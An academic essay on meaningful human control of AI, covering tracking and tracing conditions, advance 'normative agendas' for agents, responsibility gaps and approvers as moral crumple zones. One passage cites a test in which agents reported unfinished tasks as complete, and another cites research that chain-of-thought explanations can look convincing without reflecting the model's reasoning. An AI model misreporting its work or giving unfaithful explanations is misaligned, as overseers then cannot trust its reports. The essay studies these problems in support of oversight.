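Both cars overrule their drivers, but Lucy's does so in favour of something she wants, while John's does so in favour of something he ought to do but would rather not. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations on which someone acts, from normative reasons, the considerations that count for or against an act whether or not anyone acts on them. Either kind can be proximal or distal. The official's distal aim of keeping the neighbourhood together may rest on a belief that the residents want to stay. If 180 of the 200 households would gladly sell, she has a distal motivating reason but little normative reason to act on it.

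In 2022, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued that systems under meaningful human control should track only normative reasons, a position that both Baum and colleagues and Kozlovski discuss. His argument starts from the theories of responsibility on which the tracking condition rests. Someone with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy her. We doubt that she is in control because she cannot respond to the considerations that count against taking it. So when these theories explain control as responsiveness to reasons, the reasons must be normative. Meaningful human control gets much of its plausibility from these theories, so its tracking condition should also refer to normative reasons.

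On this view, a planner that dropped the buyout whenever the official asked it to keep the neighbourhood together would be failing her if the residents wanted to sell. It would be responding to her belief about the residents, but their wishes give her a reason for or against the plan, so a better planner would show her the survey.

Veluwenkamp also raised a difficulty for his own position. Some normative reasons belong to a particular person. If you have promised to repair a neighbour's roof, you have a reason to do it that a passer-by lacks. But many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that everyone has a reason to do whatever makes the world better. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral. If preventing flood damage is a reason of this kind, it is equally a reason for the official, the council and the software company. A planner that tracks that reason is not tracking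 any one of them, so we cannot use tracking to determine who controls the planner or is responsible for its plans.

This is awkward for supporters of the framework, who had hoped that tracking would help to show who is responsible. Veluwenkamp considered three responses. The first is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting several popular moral theories. The second is to go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and lose the support of the theories of responsibility. The third, which he preferred, is to use tracking only to determine whether the system responds to the right considerations, and leave responsibility entirely to the tracing condition. Tracking alone would then not distinguish the council that voted for a measure from the company that chose it for insurers, which fits the earlier finding that their planners produce the same lists.

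Kozlovski attacks the claim that only normative reasons matter. He agrees that a self-driving car should refuse if its passenger tells it to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. But he imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. Because this is a terrible decision, a car that responded only to normative reasons would apparently have to refuse. Kozlovski doubts that it should, and asks how designers should distinguish requests a car may refuse from those it may not. They could decide in advance which reasons a car may weigh, and exclude those concerning the passenger's destination.

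A defender of Veluwenkamp can reply that an adult's decision about where to go deserves respect, and so is itself a normative reason to take him there, even when he decides badly. The car would then be driving to the casino for a normative reason. The flower bed case differs because the car itself would damage someone else's property. This reply answers the objection but makes the theory less distinctive, because what people actually want becomes relevant again whenever they have a right to decide. The gambler's case also remains unclear, because his child has some claim on the money and his addiction makes it uncertain how much respect this choice deserves.

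A more practical problem is that nobody can build a planner that tracks normative reasons directly, because someone first has to judge what those reasons are. If the software company makes that judgement, the planner will track the company's beliefs about what matters, which can be as mistaken as the official's. A planner that removed the plans it rated as morally worse would replace her judgement with that of people she has never met. This is some reason to use normative considerations to add information and options, such as the residents' survey, and to be much more careful about using them to remove options.

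### Writing the reasons down in advance

If the distant aims matter and the planner can't safely guess them, the person could write them down. Baum and colleagues propose a normative agenda for AI agents for this purpose. They call the practice anticipatory oversight and contrast it with reactive oversight, in which a person checks what the agent does and steps in when something looks wrong. Reactive oversight works poorly for an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. Checking each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a review of the overall pattern may come after the harm.

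A manager who delegates to a human assistant faces a similar problem, but the assistant has learned much about the job from training and colleagues. The manager can also ask whether the assistant sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither this background knowledge nor such questioning is reliable with an AI agent, so the person has to state her distal reasons beforehand. The agenda's four kinds of content often overlap. The entries below illustrate them for the academic's secretary agent and the flood planner.

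| Content | Secretary agent | Flood planner |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes, with priorities where they conflict | Keep correspondence moving and protect research time | Reduce flood damage, with the poorest streets first |
| Authorisation boundaries | May decline meetings, but may not send out unpublished manuscripts | May use public land, but may not assume compulsory purchase |
| Considerations to weigh when no rule settles a case | The academic's commitment to supervising her students | Keeping neighbours together, including tenants |
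| Escalation triggers | An unfamiliar type of request, or a growing imbalance in whom it declines | No plan meets all the aims, or the cost estimates are very uncertain |

Escalation triggers connect the two kinds of oversight by specifying when the agent must stop and bring a person back in. The considerations handle most of the cases that a list of rules could not. For example, someone who receives many requests from the press may let her agent decline them, but she would not want it to turn away a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to contain reasons that further facts can outweigh or cancel.

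Because nobody can foresee all these facts, they describe a loop of specifying, running and inspecting. The person writes the agenda, perhaps after trying a draft on simulated cases. The agent works under it, and she then compares what the agent did with the agenda and with what she now realises she cares about. She revises the agenda for the next round. A round can take minutes, as when the agent flags one message for her, or months, as when her job changes.

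Inspection can uncover commitments that were never stated, as with the secretary agent that keeps declining students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people ask for a meeting in a week, 40 of them students, and the agent declines 21 of the students and 9 of the others. Students make up 70% of the refusals, but more tellingly, the agent turned away over half of the students and only 15% of everyone else. From these totals, she can see a commitment to her students that she had always held but never written down. She can now add it to the agenda, for example by reserving some hours each week for students who ask at short notice.

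Inspection can also reveal cases where the agenda did not say which of two considerations came first, and objections from people the agent's actions affect. The students, for example, may have their own views about how she should rank the considerations. Baum and colleagues add that the software must be able to represent reasons with their exceptions, keep records that a person can read and compare with the agenda, and apply her revisions promptly. If a change took three months to reach the agent, she would spend that time inspecting the results of an agenda she had already abandoned.

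### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that normative reasons may belong to nobody in particular. People write an agenda as holders of roles, and roles bring obligations. The academic has a reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, and a reason to keep a manuscript confidential because she belongs to an institution with rules about it. Everyone may have some reason to protect confidential work, but this reason enters her agenda through her position. The agent therefore tracks reasons that are hers, which is why she has to answer for what it does. Baum and colleagues accept that this reply covers only cases where the system tracks the reasons of someone with such a role.

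The reply works well for the academic, partly because she wrote the agenda herself. It's less clear that her responsibility comes from tracking. Two colleagues with the same role could write identical agendas, and their agents would respond to the same reasons. To know which of them must answer for a particular agent, we have to ask who set it up. That is a fact about the agent's history, the kind of fact the tracing condition was designed to cover. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution, which leaves responsibility to tracing, may therefore be closer to the truth than the reply suggests.

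Roles help with the question of whose reasons should shape a list of options. The official works for the city, and her job gives her duties to residents that the software company doesn't have. She has a special reason to follow a lawful vote of the council, but not the company's preference for avoided damage per euro. But roles can conflict. The academic may owe a report to a funder on the day a student urgently needs her, and the official may live on one of the streets that a plan would protect. The gambler is a parent as well as a passenger, so a car that tracked all of his role-based reasons would drive him home. Someone still has to decide which roles are relevant to a given piece of software.

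### Does an agenda direct more than a choice?

An agenda influences which options exist, which a later choice cannot do. The official who tells the planner to keep tenants in place may see a plan with a right of return, which she could not have obtained by choosing carefully from a list without one. In the parallel debate on weapons, Wood (2025) argues that armed forces may permissibly use systems that select and engage targets with no human input at the time, and can still keep clear lines of responsibility and control through operational constraints and targeting parameters set beforehand. If that is right for weapons, it should be easier to accept for a planner, whose mistakes an official can still catch before anything is built.

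However, the secretary example also counts against relying on advance instructions alone. The academic wrote nothing about short-notice requests before the agent started, and probably could not have thought of them. She found the problem by looking at what the agent had done. The official might also never think to mention rents in an agenda, but notice the trouble as soon as she reads that tenants must leave for a year. Someone who chooses carefully among three concrete plans may direct the result more than someone who writes a page of general values and never looks at it again. The strongest case is for doing both, and using the results of each choice to inform the next agenda. Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as an addition to reactive oversight rather than a replacement for it.

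Baum and colleagues also raise several objections to their own proposal, the most immediate being that it may create an illusion of control. An organisation can produce agendas, inspection records and a trail of revisions as a ritual, and they will still look like evidence that someone is in charge. If the software company supplies a standard agenda with 40 considerations already ticked and the official signs it, she has given formal approval to an agenda instead of a plan. Baum and colleagues think their requirements make such cases easier to recognise, but admit that the requirements do not prevent them. One way to check is to remove "keep neighbours together" from the agenda and see whether anything changes, as in the earlier comparison of a planner's lists with and without a stated aim.

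Another objection is that a person's agenda may partly repeat constraints she did not choose. An employer's data policy, a funder's contract or a regulation may dictate much of what she can write. Some of these constraints are legitimate, like the council's vote. But if the provider's default agenda fills most of the page, the user is again working within a developer's priorities, even though the document now carries her name. People affected by the system may also need a way to challenge the agenda. Tenants would gain little from being able to read it unless the city had to listen to them and they had the time and money to object.

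Agendas also change the role of luck. Two officials might write equally careful agendas, but if only one works in a city where landlords use renovations to replace their tenants, her agenda has the more damaging gap. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for the result, even if she has a good excuse and deserves no blame. People who choose afterwards are subject to a different kind of luck, because the problem may or may not be visible in the plans they read.

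How much direction an agenda gives in practice remains uncertain. Baum and colleagues make a philosophical case and report no experiment comparing people who write agendas with people who choose from lists. They don't settle how people would write agendas, or how much material an inspector can read before losing concentration. They also doubt that current agents meet the requirements they set out. They cite a live test in which Shapira and colleagues (2026) catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting unfinished tasks as complete. An inspector who relied on such reports would revise her agenda in response to things that had not happened. Baum and colleagues conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent needs an agenda and current technology cannot support one, organisations should wait before using the agent.

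Their framework is also built for a single person supervising one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it can cover several people sharing oversight, or an institution acting as the principal. A city's flood plan involves both, because the council, the planning department and the official would all have a claim to write part of the agenda and may disagree about what belongs in it.

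## The tracing condition and the person who approves

The tracing condition is meant to establish who is responsible for a plan. Tracking can't do this, because two planners can respond to exactly the same reasons while different people are responsible for them. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands what the system can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it. That person may or may not be the one who approves the plan.

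### Making a mechanism one's own

Tracing comes from the second half of Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which requires the mechanism behind an action to be the agent's own. A person makes it her own by "taking responsibility" for it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's summary, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her morally because of those effects. She must also believe both things because her evidence supports them.

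An official who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the result is random and chooses to rely on it anyway, so she can't blame the coin if things go badly. The same seems true if she knowingly approves whichever plan comes first. Her approval is a formality, but she adopted the policy of taking the first plan and is responsible for that. Her position is different if she is mistaken about what she is relying on, for example if she believes the AI planner accounts for effects on neighbourhoods when it doesn't. Whether the mistake excuses her depends on how she came to make it.

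Ownership can extend to devices. In Wood's example, he sets an office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it then turns the heating up and down without him, but the adjustments are still his. He also imagines a cleverer thermostat that detects how warm he feels. One day it cools the room because he is wearing a thick sweater, while a colleague with a medical condition is visiting. The thermostat fails to track his moral reason to keep the room warm. Wood thinks it was still under his control, and that he failed in his duty to the colleague. If so, people can own devices that track moral reasons badly. A flood planner is harder to own, though, because a software company may have set its target, whereas the user sets the thermostat's.

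Manipulation, brainwashing and strong nudging defeat ownership. Someone under their influence may still respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Some plan has to come first in a list of options, so it is hard to say where ordinary layout ends and strong nudging begins. One test is whether the official would stand by her decision after learning how the company arranged the list. Suppose the company earns a fee from a firm that builds river walls, and its planner shows photographs of flooded homes beside every alternative to a wall. An official who chose the wall would have good reason to disown that choice if she learned about the fee. If she learned only that the plans appear in order of cost, she would probably not mind.

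### The drunk driver, Jim and the pilot

Philosophers also use "tracing" more generally for cases where someone is responsible for an outcome even though she did not meet the conditions for responsibility when it happened. The usual example is a drunk driver. He may be incapable of driving properly when he crashes, but he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving, and his responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, he would be cleared, and responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

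Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases with several people, including one from the philosophers Smart and Williams about a man called Jim. A captain tells Jim to choose one prisoner to die, and will have all the prisoners shot if Jim refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility traces back to the captain, because the threat originates with him. The captain is the "choice architect" who left Jim with only tragic options.

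Jim's reasons do affect the outcome. He might choose the oldest prisoner, but he would have chosen someone else if he had thought age irrelevant. He may agonise over this selection, but he has no influence on whether somebody is shot, which the captain controlled when he composed the options.

The case suggests that whoever composed a list is responsible for what all its options have in common, and whoever chose from it is responsible for the difference between her choice and the others. Suppose a planner offers three flood plans that move 150, 200 and 300 households, although a plan that moves nobody is feasible. An official who picks the first must be able to say why she preferred it to the other two. But at least 150 households will lose their homes whichever plan she picks, and responsibility for that traces back to whoever decided how the planner makes its lists.

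This division is only a starting point, because Jim, unlike most officials, can't ask for another list or find out in advance what the captain will demand. The captain also knows what he is doing, whereas the engineer who wrote the planner's ranking rule may never have heard of this city.

The pilot's case concerns what a person can do in advance. Modern airliners have collision-avoidance systems that steer them away from nearby aircraft. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system. He can override it, and there are policies for when he should, such as when the other pilot is obviously overriding theirs. But if he is locked into a system that won't let him avoid a collision, it is too late for him to act. Van den Hoven holds that the pilot should have checked his working environment before he entered it, or had others inspect it. If he could have done this and didn't,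 he may be responsible for the crash.

No pilot can inspect everything, so he has to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If they did their work badly and he had no way of knowing, responsibility shifts to them. Users therefore have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make this unreasonably difficult.

Before the official first uses the planner, she should find out whether she can tell it to protect tenants, whether she can see which plans it left out, and whether she can send a list back. If the answer is no, she should object then, when refusing is easy, rather than when a flood is due and she has three bad plans in front of her. An official who never asked is like the drunk driver. If she did ask, and the company refused to explain its ranking, much of the responsibility shifts to the company. But some remains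 with her if she goes on using the planner, because she now knows she can't check it.

### Knowledge and responsibility in one person

The full definition of tracing requires at least one human, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets both of these conditions:

- (a) they understand, or are in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it;
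- (b) they realise, or are in a position to realise, that other people may be justified in reacting to them morally, for instance with blame, given their role and what the system does.

The same person has to satisfy both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. Nobody intends misuse, but there is still a responsibility gap. The same could happen in the flood case. The company's engineers might know that the planner doesn't account for tenants and expect the city to deal with it, while the official expects to answer for the plan and assumes that the planner does account for them.

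The words "in a position to" make the condition easier to meet. An official who never opened the manual satisfies (a) if the manual would have told her what she needed to know. This makes sense for assigning blame, since otherwise people could avoid responsibility by not reading, but less sense for control, because it allows a system that nobody actually understands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is also meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, and a person who could have understood the danger but didn't will not prevent it.

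The tracing condition also doesn't require the person who satisfies it to be the approver. If an engineer at the company knows the planner thoroughly and accepts responsibility for its effects, the system meets the condition even if the official who approves the plan understands nothing about the planner. Her signature then adds nothing to human control. To find out whether she directs the outcome, we have to check whether she herself understands the planner and accepts responsibility for its effects.

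### Herbert and the hiring software

The best-known approver in this literature is Herbert, a fictional manager who makes his company's final hiring decisions. In Kozlovski's version, Herbert first works without software. He interviews and ranks the candidates, hires Abigail, and rejects April, who complains that her ethnicity was the reason. A panel finds Herbert responsible for discrimination, and this finding could mean three things.

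The panel could mean that he is accountable, so it is appropriate to blame or punish him because he knew what he was doing, was in control of it and has no excuse. It could mean that he is answerable, as the person who can explain or justify the decision. Or it could mean that the decision is attributable to him, because it expresses his own values and shows that he is someone who discriminates.

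Baum, who also worked on the normative agenda, had earlier described a hypothetical case in which Herbert uses a decision support system. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) presents a version in which the system is biased against Black women and recommends excluding April without giving reasons. Because the system is accredited, Herbert justifiably believes that it has no such bias, and he follows the recommendation.

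They argue that Herbert isn't accountable for the discrimination. To be responsible for an action, a person must be in a position to know it under the relevant description. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he can't know that he is discriminating against her. Kozlovski thinks Herbert isn't responsible in the other two senses either. Herbert can say why he followed the system but not why it ranked April low, so he is little more than its messenger. And it would be unfair to call him racist when the result didn't reflect his values.

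Accreditation may justify Herbert's trust in the system in the first week. But suppose that after a year it has recommended rejecting 45 of 50 Black women and 100 of 200 other applicants, and that Herbert has seen every recommendation. Rejection rates of 90% and 50% don't prove bias, since the groups may differ in relevant ways, but they are a good reason to investigate. If he never does, his ignorance is partly his own fault, and his responsibility for April's rejection traces back to his failure to investigate.

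We can also separate the ranking from Herbert's decision to rely on it. He can't explain the ranking, but he can explain why he relied on it and what he checked. If he checked nothing for a year, we can blame him for that. His decision may also reveal something about his values, though that would be indifference to treating applicants fairly rather than hostility to Black women. So he can bear all three kinds of responsibility for relying on the system, even where he can't bear any of them for its bias. This will not fully satisfy April, who wants to know why she didn't get the job.

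### What an approver has to understand

The definition of tracing doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Kozlovski asks whether knowing how the system typically behaves is enough or one needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and says the framework is deliberately vague so that it can fit different settings. Knowing the typical behaviour isn't enough, since Herbert could know that his system usually gives sensible recommendations and still miss the bias. Requiring expert knowledge seems too demanding, because a pilot can use a collision-avoidance system well without being able to build one, as long as he knows when to overrule it. Similarly, an approver has to know enough to recognise when she shouldn't rely on the system.

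Even this can be demanding. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous drone, including the accuracy and power of its weapons, whether it can comply with the law where it is deployed, whether it needs closer supervision, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure requires it.

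For a flood plan, the official would need to know at least:

- what the plan will do, and to whom;
- which data the forecasts depend on, and where those data are poor;
- how the planner ranks plans, and which feasible plans it left out;
- what she could discover that would make the plan a mistake.

She doesn't need to understand the hydraulic model if an engineer has checked it and can tell her where it is unreliable. The last item is probably the best test of her understanding. If she knows that the damage estimates come from insurance claims, for example, she can say she would reject the plan if most of the poorest households turned out to be uninsured. If she can't think of anything that would change her mind, she can't refuse the plan for a good reason, even if she has read a lot about it.

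### Explanation as a remedy

An obvious remedy is to have the system explain its recommendations. Baum, Mantel and colleagues argue that Herbert needs an explanation of the recommendation to be responsible for his decision, and that the most suitable kind gives reasons. According to Kozlovski, they propose that the explanation show which pieces of information counted for and against the recommendation and how strongly, and that it be short enough for Herbert to follow. If it showed that April's ethnicity had counted against her, he would know that following the recommendation meant discriminating.

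Kozlovski points out that a short explanation may not exist. A system may use thousands of variables that each make only a marginal difference, so singling out a few could mislead. He thinks explanations may still be enough for accountability, which mainly requires ruling out clearly bad reasons, but they do less for attributability. The philosopher Zeiser, whom he discusses, holds that a decision is attributable to someone only if the value judgements in it reflect their own. Herbert may learn from an explanation that the system gives more weight to long experience than to recent training, but that judgement becomes his only if he considers it and agrees. Explanations are also especially limited when options are on a par, meaning that the reasons support several choices and don't settle which is best.

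The explanation may also be false. Engineers can build a model simple enough to read directly, but this takes expertise and considerable computing resources. They can also build a second model to interpret the first, but its account may be only a plausible story. Large language models can write out the steps of their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Barez and colleagues warned in 2025, in a passage that Kozlovski quotes, that these chains can look coherent and convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer, and that this "is not a rare anomaly". We would still need to test a particular hiring system or planner to learn how often it would mislead its user.

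Suppose the system's explanation for April's low ranking is that she lacks management experience, when in fact her ethnicity made the difference. Herbert would be worse off than with no explanation, because he now has a respectable reason to give April and may stop looking for another. He could test the explanation by resubmitting her application with more management experience, and then with only the signs of her ethnicity changed. If the ranking changed only in the second test, the stated reason would not be the one that mattered. The same counterfactual test shows whether a planner responds to an official's aims.

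The test also reveals the bias without any explanation, which supports Santoni de Sio's 2024 view that explainability is one useful element in a larger strategy but is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. It isn't sufficient because explanations can be false or unmanageably long. Whether it is necessary depends on the kind of responsibility. Herbert can learn from tests that he shouldn't trust the system, and we can hold him accountable if he ignores the results. But he may not be able to tell April why he rejected her from test results alone. For that, he needs reasons that apply to her case, from either the system or his own reading of her application.

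Another remedy is to ask the approver questions. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a second system that argues against the decision a doctor is about to make. It illustrates the need for such a system with the case of a 40-year-old man who had had back pain for over a year. A decision support tool estimated a 28% chance that surgery would help him, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment, which did not cure the pain. A physiotherapist there then thought of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and three months after surgery he had no symptoms.

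The physiotherapist's question helped the surgeon. A clear account of how the tool arrived at 28% might not have, because the tool's data did not capture what was unusual about this patient. The proposed machine would generate such questions from the weakest evidence for the doctor's decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and any missing test that could have changed the recommendation. The version for back pain was still hypothetical in 2023, so the case shows only that a good question can help. A doctor might also learn to dismiss the machine's questions without answering them. But to answer one, she has to give a reason of her own, which she does not have to do to accept an explanation.

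### Three replies when nobody seems responsible

Suppose that Herbert, the developers and the company all did everything we could reasonably expect. April has still suffered discrimination, and nobody seems to be responsible for it.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to close the gap by designing the whole arrangement of people and technology to fit human reasons and capacities. They reject three common views: that the gap is new and can't be closed, that it is a false problem, and that a new law or technical tool would be enough to close it. On this approach, tracing depends partly on training and job design. For cars with driver assistance, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want research on whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part when needed, and new training and licensing where they are not. Herbert's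 employer could similarly give him time to read applications, teach him how the system fails, and authorise him to suspend it.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent and distracts from the real problem. It may seem incoherent because a "gap" suggests that someone ought to be responsible who isn't, but if nobody meets the conditions, "nobody" is the correct answer. They prefer to talk about control gaps, which arise when the causal control an agent exercises falls short of the moral control it should possess or emulate. The hiring system, for example, largely determines who gets a job but doesn't respond to the wrongness of discrimination. They suggest four ways to close such gaps: artificial agents that attain moral agency, meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control. In *What responsibility gaps are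 and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

This reply directs attention to preventing the next case, which is surely more useful than arguing over whom to blame for the last one, but it does less for April. People built, bought and used the system that caused her rejection, so she can reasonably expect one of them to talk to her.

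The third reply gives her someone to ask. Baum and colleagues defend "strict moral answerability", which they take from Kiener. It is strict in the legal sense, because it doesn't depend on intention, recklessness or negligence. People who set up an AI agent must answer for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did everything right. Answering means giving reasons and does not yet involve blame. They may justify what happened by showing that it wasn't wrong, or excuse it by admitting the fault and showing why it would be unfair to blame them. If they can do neither, they are open to blame.

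The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for an action only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and they have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues borrow Kiener's reply, which distinguishes an opportunity at the moment of action from an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The academic with the secretary agent may have had no chance to stop one confidential draft from reaching the wrong person, but she could take precautions against leaks in general, and doing so is a way of responding to the reasons against leaking.

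Baum and colleagues' account concerns people who direct agents through a normative agenda, but it can be extended to Herbert, whose role presumably requires him to guard against unfair hiring. It then conflicts with Kozlovski's view that Herbert isn't answerable because he can't explain the ranking. Baum and colleagues hold that the people whose interests a role protects have a right to demand an answer, even when no technical explanation is available. This seems the better view of what April is owed, since otherwise an employer could avoid answering to applicants by buying a system that nobody understands. Herbert might have to say that he trusted the accreditation, describe the checks he made, and apologise. This is a poor answer, but April can question it, and she could learn from it that nobody had tested the system for bias.

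Several people can be answerable at once. Baum and colleagues hold the system's provider answerable too if the system failed to follow reasonable instructions. The provider's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation.

The last two replies are compatible. Baum and colleagues themselves describe the main task as closing a control gap by building systems whose risks are morally acceptable. They use strict answerability to address the harm that still occurs.

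### The signer as a crumple zone

Any rule that makes the approver responsible can be abused. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a similar way, blaming the nearest human protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

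An approver can easily become a scapegoat. Haselager and colleagues describe people who end up "under" the loop, formally approving decisions without genuine reflection. After an accident, the approval is still on file with the approver's name, but the ranking rule may have been chosen years earlier in a meeting nobody remembers. A company could even prefer an approver who doesn't influence the results, since she costs little and can take the blame when something goes wrong.

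Kozlovski discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. He says that picking the safety driver or a software engineer and declaring that person responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition. The responsible person needs suitable physical and mental training, and the system has to make it technically possible for her to act on her responsibility.

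Strict answerability may seem to increase the danger, because it applies even to people who did nothing wrong. Its defenders can reply that answering is different from being at fault. But a newspaper or an angry employer may not make that distinction, and an official who has to explain a disaster in public will probably feel punished. Requiring that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions protects her better. If Herbert had no power to test the hiring system, reject its advice or refuse to use it, he had no real precaution to take, and April's questions should go to whoever had that power. A clause in his contract making him responsible for every rejection would not change this.

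## Choosing when reasons do not settle the question

Even if an AI flood planner responded to every relevant reason and the official understood exactly how it worked, there might still be no best plan. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination, meaning that the reasons neither make one option best nor make the options equally good. Someone still has to choose a plan, and the reasons alone can't explain why that person chose one plan over another.

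### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who must choose irrevocably between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Even if neither career is better, Raz thought, nobody could seriously suggest that the two have exactly the same value. He also thought such cases were normal, because people usually have several options that it would be reasonable to take and not unreasonable to avoid.

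The usual argument that such options are not equal is that a small improvement to one may not make it better than the other. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, takes this argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone tastes apple pie and lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. If they were equally tasty, improving the pie with whipped cream would make it tastier than the sorbet, but she may still be unable to rank them. Similarly, if the official thought the river wall and the upstream storage were exactly equal, another 100,000 euros of avoided damage should make her prefer the wall, so if she still doesn't prefer it, the two were not equal.

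The dessert example is also meant to rule out ignorance, since the person choosing has tried both desserts and nobody knows better than she does how they taste to her. By contrast, an investor who can't decide between two shares could do so if she knew their future prices. The official's case is less clear, because she doesn't know how often the river will flood, and it is hard to say whether she could rank the flood plans if she did. The dessert example makes it plausible that reasons sometimes don't settle a choice, but it doesn't show how much of the official's difficulty comes from this.

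The lack of a common unit does not by itself explain why reasons fail to settle a choice. Justice has no unit, but Kozlovski points out that an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that the options in a hard choice are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. A person can settle such a choice by committing to one option, which means putting her will behind some feature of it. This gives her a new reason to take it, so someone who commits to music then has more reason to be a clarinettist than a lawyer. A person can instead drift, taking an option intentionally but without committing to it.

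Other philosophers think that "better" is vague in these cases and that we may arbitrarily adopt any of several acceptable, more precise meanings. Chang replies in *Human in the Loop!* that the fact that two options are on a par never makes it permissible to flip a coin, though she treats outside considerations, such as saving time, separately. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) denies that arbitrary picking is wrong in every hard choice, which seems right at least for choices like which dessert to order. On all these views, reasons leave part of the choice open, and a person or a program has to settle it.

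### Invented weights and missing answers

Kozlovski argues that both tracking and tracing run into trouble when reasons don't settle a choice. His example for tracking is a mutiny over unpaid wages or poor conditions. Officers have responded to mutinies with everything from negotiation to executions, and the commander has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A designer could assign each consideration a precise weight and have software calculate the best response. Kozlovski finds this absurd because several responses are valid and there is no best one to find, however much information or computing power is available. Tracking only normative reasons doesn't help, since they often fail to settle the choice themselves.

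Some invented prices show what a planner has to do to produce a single recommendation. Suppose it scores each plan by the damage avoided, in millions of euros, minus a price for the plan's drawbacks. The storage plan avoids 90 and loses 10 for the farmland, so it scores 80. The wall avoids 100 and loses r for closing off the riverbank:

wall = 100 − r, storage = 80

Suppose reasonable people could set r anywhere from 10 to 30. The wall scores higher if r is below 20, and the storage scores higher if it is above. The planner needs one figure, so it might use 19 and recommend the wall by 81 to 80. It would have recommended the storage with 21, and no fact about the river shows that 19 is more accurate than 21.

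Kozlovski's discussion of tracing starts with a meal-planning system that recommends a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". The user asks why it didn't choose the pear. The system responds that the pear's sweetness is also a good reason and that creaminess is not a better one, then repeats that the banana is creamy. The user is baffled, because the system has given a reason for the banana but no reason for choosing it over the pear.

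This matters more when a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B. If the system gives A's age as the reason, the doctor can check that this is not an obviously bad reason. But other factors favour B, and she can't say why they counted for less. Kozlovski concludes that she can't properly answer for the recommendation unless she knows which trade-offs the designers built into the system.

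A doctor who decided without software also couldn't show that A was the better choice. But she could tell B's family that there was a good case for either patient, that her hospital gives priority to those who have waited longest, and that she is prepared to defend this policy. An explanation therefore has to identify a priority that some person or institution has adopted, but it doesn't have to prove that the alternative was worse. The software's weights may not correspond to any such priority.

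### Who directs an open choice

If we combine Kozlovski's problem with Chang's account of commitment, we get an argument about option sets that neither of them makes:

1. Some choices that planners put to people are ones that reasons do not settle.
2. Where reasons favour one option, a good planner and a good chooser will agree on it, so little depends on who chooses.
3. Where reasons do not settle the choice, it expresses the chooser's ends, meaning what she is prepared to stand for.
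4. A planner that settles such a choice substitutes its own weights for her ends.
5. It therefore takes over direction in the cases where it matters most who chooses, even if every plan it recommends is reasonable.

Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, rather than on how high the stakes are or whether the decision is personal.

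Kozlovski thinks planners often face open choices, but says that researchers still need to establish this with real cases. A sceptic could say that there is always a best plan and we are just bad at finding it. If so, a good enough planner might find it, and there would be less reason to leave the choice to a person. But as long as nobody can show that 19 is the right price for a riverbank, using it is a guess that someone should be responsible for.

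When one plan is obviously best, who chooses it makes little difference to the result, provided the planner and the official have the same facts and aims. It still matters who chooses, because real planners make mistakes that a person might catch, and residents may have a right to a decision by people they elected.

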